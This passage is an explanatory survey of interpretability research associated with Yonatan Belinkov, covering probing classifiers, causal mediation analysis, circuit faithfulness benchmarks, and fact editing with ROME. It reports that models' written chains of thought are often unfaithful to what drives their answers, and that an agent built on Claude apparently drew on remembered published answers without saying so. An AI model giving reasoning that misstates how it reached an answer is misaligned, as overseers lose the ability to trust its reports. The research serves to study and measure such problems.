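# Yonatan Belinkov on what interpretability methods can and cannot establish

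## What a probing classifier shows and what it leaves open

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, has worked in the field since his doctorate at MIT and has written repeatedly about how much its methods prove. A researcher may claim that some information is present in a model, that the model uses it, that it sits in a particular place, or that knowing this helps to repair the model. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. Probing classifiers, the method Belinkov started with, mainly provide evidence that information is present.

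According to the Israel Young Academy, Belinkov finished his doctorate in 2018, did postdoctoral research at Harvard and is now an associate professor. He speaks only for himself in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method; in a magazine interview with the Azrieli Foundation (2023); and in a short talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025). Most of his other papers have several authors, who share the conclusions.

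### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text or a word missing from the middle. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. The list that a layer produces for an input is called a representation. Each number in it is called an activation, and the unit that computes that number is called a neuron.

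Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the numbers representing "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Many experiments before 2020 used an older design, the LSTM, which reads one word at a time and updates a running state after each word.

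Belinkov told the Azrieli Foundation that the network's computation takes place in a space of "maybe 1,000 dimensions", and that in this sense the network is "really a black box". The activations are unlabelled, so nobody can tell by looking at a thousand of them whether the model represents "walk" as a verb.

### How probing works

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input from a model's internal representation of it. In the notation of Belinkov's review, the original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y*, and f_l(x) is the representation of *x* at layer *l*. The researcher freezes *f*, runs it on text annotated for some property *z*, records the representations, and trains a probe *g* to predict *z* from them. In the review's example, *f* classifies a text as positive or negative, while *g* predicts parts of speech from *f*'s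 representations. Researchers now also train probes for properties outside grammar, such as whether an answer is false.

Belinkov writes a probe's score as PERF(*g*, *f*, D_O, D_P), where *g* is the probe, *f* is the model, D_O is the data that trained the model, and D_P is the data that trained the probe. People usually conclude from a high score on new text that the model has learned something about *z*, but the score also depends on the probe and both datasets.

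In 2017 Belinkov and his co-authors inferred a lot from probe accuracy. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained LSTM translation systems on TED talks, froze them, and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech and fuller grammatical tags. They treated the probe's accuracy as "a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations", and so as a measure of how well the translation system had learned the relevant features. Representations from the first layer gave better tagging than those from the second, although adding the second layer improved translation. They suggested that lower layers learn word structure while higher layers focus more on meaning. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) went further and treated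 probe accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the translation model itself on the tagging task.

### Baselines and memorizing

Judging whether a probe's score is high, such as the 87.8 Belinkov uses in the review, requires comparing it with other scores. One lower baseline is the score from always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) probed the transformer BERT for named entities (people, places, organizations) and reached 93.53%, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.09%. A stricter baseline is the score from probing a copy of the model with random weights, and the studies Belinkov cites found that probes extract a significant amount of information even from such a copy. For an upper comparison, one can train a dedicated system to predict *z* straight from the text. In the 2017 morphology study, the best Arabic-English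 representations gave 81.66% on full grammatical tags, against 84.1% for a dedicated tagger.

A probe can also beat every baseline by memorizing words. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training data, the probe can learn to label it a verb without using anything the model encodes about grammar. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

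In an invented example, a probe tags 88% of words correctly, and the same kind of probe, trained on the random labels, gets 85%. The first probe's selectivity is 88 − 85 = 3 points. Random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the 85% must come from recognizing words, and most of the 88% could come from the same source. A simpler probe in the same example scores 86% on parts of speech and 50% on the random labels. Its selectivity is 36 points, so its 86% is better evidence about the representation even though the raw score is lower. The first result leaves open whether the representation encodes parts of speech.

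Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer, the kind used in the 2017 translation studies, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The choice of measure can also change how layers rank. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower on selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4, possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Hewitt and Liang did not test translation models, so their results don't overturn the 2017 finding about layers, but they give a reason to doubt that accuracy alone could establish it.

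Control tasks have also drawn criticism. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that a control task permanently labels "love" as either a noun or a verb, though in English it can be both. They argued that the best solution is therefore to memorize each word's label, which makes the task little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own probe scored 74.48% on them and so looked unselective, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

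The method is still used despite these complaints. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position removes that advantage. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

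### Which probe, which data, which property

Selectivity favours simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available. In information-theoretic terms, training a probe estimates the mutual information between a representation and a property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and a weak probe underestimates it. But as Hewitt and Liang pointed out, if a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Finding that a property is present then shows little about the representation, because the raw text would pass the same test.

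It may be more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract a property than whether it can at all. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this as the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the description of the probe. A property that takes an elaborate probe to extract needs a longer code. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together over a range of probes, because either number alone is easy to game.

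Belinkov's review also objects that researchers want to learn about tasks and architectures but work with particular datasets. Two models usually differ in their training data as well as their design, so a difference between their probe scores could come from either, and Belinkov found few experiments that held one fixed while varying the other. A further objection is that the experimenter must choose the property to probe for, *z*, in advance. This restricts the work to properties for which annotations exist, often only in English, and to properties that someone already expected to matter. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) partly addresses the language restriction by building a control task for African part-of-speech data. The restriction to expected properties is harder to remove. Belinkov knew of only one attempt, which used a method that identified categories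 without having them specified in advance. Some matched known properties, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others were new.

### Present but not needed

A probe that passes all of these checks still supplies only correlational evidence. It shows that the property can be predicted from the representation, but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov and Glass (2018) made this point well before Belinkov's 2021 review, warning in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that a network does not necessarily use the information a classifier finds in it. They cited a translation study in which a probe recovered tense about 90% of the time, while the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

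Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this warning in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They kept only the 69,652 of MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets of models for tense, using test words that the probe had not seen in training so that it could not score well by memorizing words.

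The probes were almost equally accurate in both cases. For an LSTM model that averages its states over the sentence, the probe predicted tense with 82.93% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.79% after training in which tense was useless. Guessing gives 50%. When the team fixed the subject's grammatical number instead, the figures were 79.53% and 78.81%. For the object's number, they were 76.11% and 75.48%.

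Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the initial lists of numbers for each word, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings, the same model's tense score after ordinary training on the full dataset fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. On the smaller matched datasets, the scores were still nearly equal whether tense was free to vary (63.75%) or fixed (63.07%). In a last test, the task was to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers scattered the letter "c" at random through half of the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a "c" at well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this irrelevant information while doing the main task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep it.

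This result shows that finding a property with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it. If a high probe score were a sign of use, the score should have dropped when the property became useless, but it barely changed. The experiment was limited to three properties and didn't include transformers. Unlike the models tested, a model trained to predict words has an obvious need for tense, but we know that from the task, not from the probe.

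### Whether models use what probes find

To find out what information a model uses, a researcher has to change something inside it and observe the output. This kind of causal intervention can target single neurons or attention heads, as in causal mediation analysis, or it can start from a probe. In the review, Belinkov contrasts the conclusions of two studies that started from a probe.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. This is hard when a noun of the other number comes between them, as in "the estimate by the economists suggests". They trained probes to predict singular or plural from the model's internal state. Just after the model processed the subject, they nudged its activations to bring the probe's prediction closer to the right answer, then ran the model on the rest of the sentence.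 The model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 85.4% of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of grammatical nonsense sentences, up from 70.7%. Its predictions on a small set of other text changed little. The researchers concluded that probes can pick up features the model actually uses.

Elazar and colleagues deleted information instead. (Belinkov commented on their paper but is not an author.) They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's final representations, then used a projection to remove the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the resulting representations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

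| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction, intact (%) | Word prediction, random removal (%) | Word prediction, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
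| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of use, since targeted removal did a lot of harm and random removal did little. The evidence in the dependency row is much weaker, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random was almost as destructive as targeted removal. Surprisingly, word prediction got slightly better without phrase boundaries, even though a probe found them easily. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the damage that removal caused, though six is a small sample for concluding that there is none.

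The researchers interpreted the phrase result cautiously because they had removed only information that a linear probe can read, and only from the last layer. The model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundaries from middle layers, accuracy fell somewhat.

The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. Giulianelli and colleagues showed that one probe, for one property, had found something the model responds to, and Elazar and colleagues showed that this is not true of every accurate probe. The tests also differed. Giulianelli and colleagues pushed the correct answer into the model, which showed that the later computation reacts to such a push, while Elazar and colleagues tested whether the model could do without the information. Both studies answered the question about use by intervening on the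 model.

### The verdict of the 2021 review

At the end of the review, Belinkov writes, "Absolute claims about representation *quality* seem difficult to make." He and his co-authors had based claims of this kind on probe accuracy in 2017. He considers relative claims easier to support. With good controls, a researcher can say that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. An early draft called this only a promising direction. The last word of the subtitle also changed, from "Alternatives" in that draft to "Advances" in the version published in *Computational Linguistics* (Belinkov 2022).

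Belinkov was less hopeful about practical benefits and found few cases in which probing had led to a better model. In one case, the finding that lower layers handle local information encouraged engineers to build a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately. He recommended different checks for different aims: control tasks for properties of words, control datasets like those of Ravichander and colleagues for properties of sentences, a measure of the probe's complexity for claims about how easily information can be extracted, and an intervention for claims that the model uses the information.

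## Causal interventions and the faithfulness of explanations

Giulianelli et al. and Elazar et al. both used a probe to decide what to change inside a model. Causal mediation analysis doesn't need a probe because it tests the model's own units directly. Belinkov helped introduce the method to the study of language models in 2020. He has since co-authored a survey of it, a benchmark for comparing its variants, and a critical study of AI agents that apply it.

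### The indirect effect

A mediator is an internal unit, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, through which an input affects the output. Its indirect effect is the change in some measure of the output when a researcher sets the mediator to another value and leaves the input alone. The survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, gives this formula:

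IE(*m*; *x*; *z*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the input, *m* is the output measure and *z* is the mediator. The mediator takes the value *z*₁ by itself on *x*, and the researcher replaces it with *z*₂. The "do" marks a value forced from outside.

In an invented example, the prompt is "The nurse said that" and *m* is the probability that the next word is "she" minus the probability that it is "he". The model normally gives "she" 30% and "he" 10%, so *m* is 20 points. The researcher runs the model on "The man said that" and records the output of one attention head. The researcher then runs the nurse prompt again, replacing that head's output with the recorded one and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Now "she" gets 24% and "he" 18%, so *m* is 6 points and the head's indirect effect is 20 − 6 = 14 points. If the same replacement at another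 head leaves *m* at 19, that head's indirect effect is 1 point. A probe might predict gender equally well from either head, but the model's output on this prompt depends far more on the first.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), with Belinkov as one of three equal first authors, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure an indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only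 the mediator to its value from the "man" prompt.

To study neurons, they put 169 professions into 17 sentence templates to make 2,873 prompts. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the more likely continuation shows whether the model links "she" to the nurse or the farmer. The average total effect on the profession prompts was 112.28 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

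A few components were enough to reproduce the effect. In the small model, replacing the values of 10 attention heads matched the result of replacing all 144, and the first six heads the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. About 4% of neurons matched the effect of all of them together, and 57% of those were in the word embeddings or the first layer. In the randomly initialized model, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

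But many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the 10 heads match a net result that includes these opposing contributions. Testing units one at a time can also mislead. The separate indirect effects of all neurons in the small model added up to 4.0, while replacing all the neurons at once gave 112.3. For attention heads, the sum came within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2. The pattern was also less clear in models that fill in missing words. In BERT, the effect looked concentrated or spread out depending on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

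### What counts as a mechanism

In the literature on causality, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. Mueller and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt this definition, since many use "mechanistic" for any attempt to reverse-engineer a network. In their example, a model's refusal of a request might depend on an internal concept of toxicity or on a superficial cue, such as the mention of a demographic group. Both would produce the same refusal, but a model that relies on the concept is much more likely to behave well on new requests. A complete causal graph would show which of the two the refusal depends on.

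Probes can return many false positives by this standard, and so can sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and people can often name the ones an autoencoder finds. But the autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the model to use those directions. The evidence is correlational until someone changes a direction and observes the output. The survey still recommended such methods as a strong starting point for researchers who have no hypothesis about how a model performs a task.

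### Where interventions fall short

One problem with interventions, according to the survey, is that the result depends on the choice of unit. One neuron may respond to capitalized words, animal names and single digits, and attention heads almost always have several roles. A large indirect effect therefore shows that a unit matters, but not which of its roles matters. A direction may isolate one concept better, but there are infinitely many directions, and finding the right one usually requires training extra parameters that can overfit, as a probe can.

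When researchers remove an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes and the head looks unimportant. Interventions on large units, by contrast, often disturb behaviour that the researcher did not mean to affect.

An exact search takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate run for every unit, and *n* neurons can form 2ⁿ different groups. Attribution patching instead estimates every unit's effect from a few passes through the model, using gradients, which show how the output responds to very small changes. The survey calls such approximations "technically not causal and not always accurate", because they extrapolate from a tiny change to a full replacement without making that replacement.

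### Measuring the faithfulness of a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to researchers, carries out a given task. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. For a circuit, the usual test is to disable everything outside it and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. The survey complained that researchers used the word in contradictory ways, and the next year Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a standard. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and the paper's list of contributions credits Belinkov with its conceptualization. It defines faithfulness as

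*f* = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

where *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. To disable a component, the researchers give it the value it would have on a counterfactual prompt, usually one with a different answer. The measure *m* is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

Suppose *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything disabled and 4 for a circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Another circuit might reach 6, which gives 1.25, because it leaves out components that hurt performance. That is a good result for someone looking for the parts that help with the task, but as an explanation of what the full model does, 1.25 is as far from 1 as 0.75 is.

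MIB therefore reports two scores. Each covers ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method's score doesn't depend on a convenient choice of size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of *f*, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best.

The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification, so they could directly measure how well a method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

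| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2, Mary-and-John task (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen 2.5, same task | Distance, Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact indirect effect of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

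The approximate methods did well, and the multi-step version of attribution patching was the best overall. Surprisingly, exact indirect effects gave the best circuit in GPT-2 but a poor one in Qwen, and they ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran the exact method, which is slow, on fewer examples. They also note that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are disabled together. Vig and colleagues had seen the same kind of gap between the separate and joint effects of neurons.

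A second part of MIB tests whether a model contains a particular variable. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, say which activations hold one of its variables, and replace those activations with values from another prompt. If the proposal is right, the model's answer should change as the algorithm predicts. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher replaces the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. No method found this variable reliably. The best score was 65% in Llama 3.1, and the results for Gemma 2 were at chance. The model may not use a carry at all, or may represent it in a form that these methods miss.

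The methods did better on the hypothesis that a model answering multiple-choice questions first works out the position of the right option. A method that trains directions to fit the hypothesis reached 93% in Gemma's best layer, while selected neurons reached 84% and sparse autoencoder features 65%. Across the benchmark, autoencoder features generally did no better than plain neurons. This weakens the survey's recommendation to start with autoencoder features, at least when the researcher already knows which variable to look for.

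### Testing the reasoning a model writes down

Models also explain their own answers by writing out their reasoning first. Earlier tests of this reasoning mostly altered the text and checked whether the answer changed. But a model can often recover a deleted fact from its weights, so an unchanged answer proves little. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Belinkov and colleagues changed the weights instead. They split the reasoning into sentences, trained the model to assign a lower probability to one sentence, and had it answer the question again without writing out its reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted that sentence as faithful, meaning that it reflected something the model relied on.

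They tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and checked that the training did little other damage. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, the targeted sentences became 43.2% less probable on average, while 98.3% of its answers to other questions stayed the same. Unlearning a single sentence often changed the answer. People generally did not find the sentences that most affected the models' answers plausible as reasons.

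Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound. An answer may stay unchanged because the written reasoning was unfaithful, because the unlearning failed, or because the model had another way to reach the same answer. But a single influential sentence is enough for the whole explanation to count as faithful, which makes it easier for long explanations to pass. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also points out that the test applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning.

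### When the published explanation is the answer key

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what each component does. They have begun to give this work to AI agents, and the obvious way to grade an agent is to check whether it reproduces published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), with Belinkov as last author, tried this on six circuit analyses. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in each circuit. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and revised its view, using an average of 14.2 tool calls. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

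The agent appeared competitive with the human experts. But a simpler system, which saw a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass, did about as well, so the team looked more closely at what the grades meant.

Some of the agent's apparent errors turned out to be problems with the published answers. One paper had described a head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may describe part of what the head does, but it is a poor basis for marking a different description wrong.

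Agreement with the published answer could be equally misleading, because Claude might have remembered that answer. When asked to describe the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 without running any experiments, Claude listed specific heads and their functions from memory. This problem was easy to miss because Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and its answers there were imperfect and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. To see how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed shuffled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy dropped sharply once shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, either because it remembered the answers or because it could still see the pattern through the noise.

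Haklay and colleagues then proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change as the distance between the two heads. Each grouping of heads is scored from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups.

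| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary-and-John task, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on all five tasks, so the human researchers had found something real. But the published groups' scores are far from 1, and the agent's best run scored higher on three of the tasks. Using the best of several runs favors the agent, whose average was below the published score on every task. Even so, the results give little reason to treat published explanations as ground truth. They are testable hypotheses, and some fit better than others.

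### Explanations of random networks

A broader objection is that interpretability methods can find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and so found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper collects similar results from AI, including evidence that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

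It traces much of the problem to redundancy, which it illustrates with a tiny network. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network still gives the right answer with either unit disabled, so the circuits {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {*A*} and {*B*}. Indirect effects can mislead here too. When *X* is 1, setting either unit alone to 0 doesn't change the output, although together the two units carry the whole signal. An indirect effect is thus a well-defined number, but a large one doesn't establish that the mechanism is located in that unit.

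Vig and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by testing a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which showed almost no bias and no concentration among its heads. MIB also addresses the objection only in part. Its methods clearly beat random circuits on most tasks and mostly ranked the connections of the known circuit well. They also failed to find the carry, so they don't confirm every hypothesis. MIB also replaces single variables, and this kind of test settles the case of the tiny network. When *X* is 0, forcing *A* to 1 changes the output, which the circuit {*B*} doesn't account for. But in larger networks, a high score for one explanation doesn't rule out an equally high score for an incompatible one.

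The swap test would show that *A* and *B* are interchangeable, but only if both were already in the circuit under study. It also checks how heads are grouped but does not check whether the description of a group is correct. Both studies take their random controls from trained models (random circuits in MIB and random groups in the swap test), so neither control shows what the same method would find in an untrained network.

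*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing that directly by running the whole method on copies of the network with randomized weights. Twenty copies can be enough. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1/21, or just under 5%. When a trained network contains several equally faithful circuits, this test would not show which one is right, and the paper recommends reporting all of them.

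## Whether locating a fact in a model tells you how to edit it

A large indirect effect shows that the output depends on a particular unit, but researchers often want to draw two further conclusions, each of which is a separate claim. If restoring the activity at some site brings back an answer the model had lost, they may infer that the weights at that site store the fact, and then that the site is the best place to edit it.

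Belinkov is the last author of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the paper that did most to connect locating a fact with editing it. It introduced causal tracing, a way to locate a fact in a model, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a way to rewrite a single fact at that location. The later dispute is mostly about whether ROME's success is evidence that causal tracing found the right place.

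### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher records every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial lists of numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely. The third run starts from the same noisy input, but the researcher restores the activations at one word position and one layer to their clean values. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

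If *o* is the right answer, the total effect of the noise is P_clean(*o*) − P_corrupted(*o*), and the indirect effect of restoring a site is P_restored(*o*) − P_corrupted(*o*). Causal tracing puts a normal value into a corrupted run and measures how much of the answer's probability returns, whereas Vig and colleagues put an altered value into a normal run.

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the full state at layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle"), recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as one would expect just before the model gives its answer, but the effect at the end of the subject's name was surprising.

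They then restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. For this comparison they restored several neighbouring layers at once because a single layer contributes little, so the method identifies a region more reliably than an exact layer.

A further test froze the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values while restoring a clean state. Restoring a low layer then had hardly any effect, but restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle feed-forward layers must process the subject's name before the model can produce the answer.

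Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in an encoding of the subject and output remembered properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any given fact equally well. So they localized facts to a type of layer, a range of depths and a word position, but did not claim that each fact belongs in one particular layer.

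### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME changes a model's weights permanently, unlike tracing, which changes activations for a single run. ROME treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, *W*, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* is the list of numbers that reaches *W* when the model processes the end of a subject's name, and the value *v* = *Wk* is what the layer adds to the model's running state.

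To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key, *k*\*, by averaging the subject's key over texts in which the name follows different random words. It then uses gradient descent to find a new value, *v*\*, which is a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris". The search penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's location but not what kind of thing it is.

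The new matrix must map *k*\* to *v*\* and otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *C* summarizes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so the update has rank one. As a simple example, suppose *C* is the identity matrix, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), its current value is (2, 0) and its new value is (0, 3). Then *Λ* is (−2, 3), and the edited layer adds *Λ* times the first entry of whatever key it receives. This changes the Space Needle's value from (2, 0) to (0, 3). The value for a subject with the key (0, 1) stays the same, but a subject with the key (0.5, 0.5) has half of *Λ* added to its value, so an edit can also affect subjects with similar keys.

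To measure such spillover, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and questions about similar subjects. The table gives the results for 7,500 edits. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and the third shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects. MEND is a rival method that trains a second network to propose weight changes.

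| Method, GPT-2 XL | New fact, original wording (%) | New fact, rephrased (%) | Similar subjects unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The other methods either failed to carry the new fact over to other wordings or also changed facts about similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided both problems. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. They also reported that human readers found text from the model edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from the more constrained kind of fine-tuning.

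The team also used ROME to check the tracing results. They applied it at every combination of layer and word position and found that edits worked best at the end of the subject's name. Generalization to other wordings peaked at layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified. They took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". They thus relied on successful editing to move from the first claim to the second.

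### Edit success and tracing for individual facts

The average results for tracing and editing matched, but both can peak in the middle layers on average even if tracing doesn't show where to edit any particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact.

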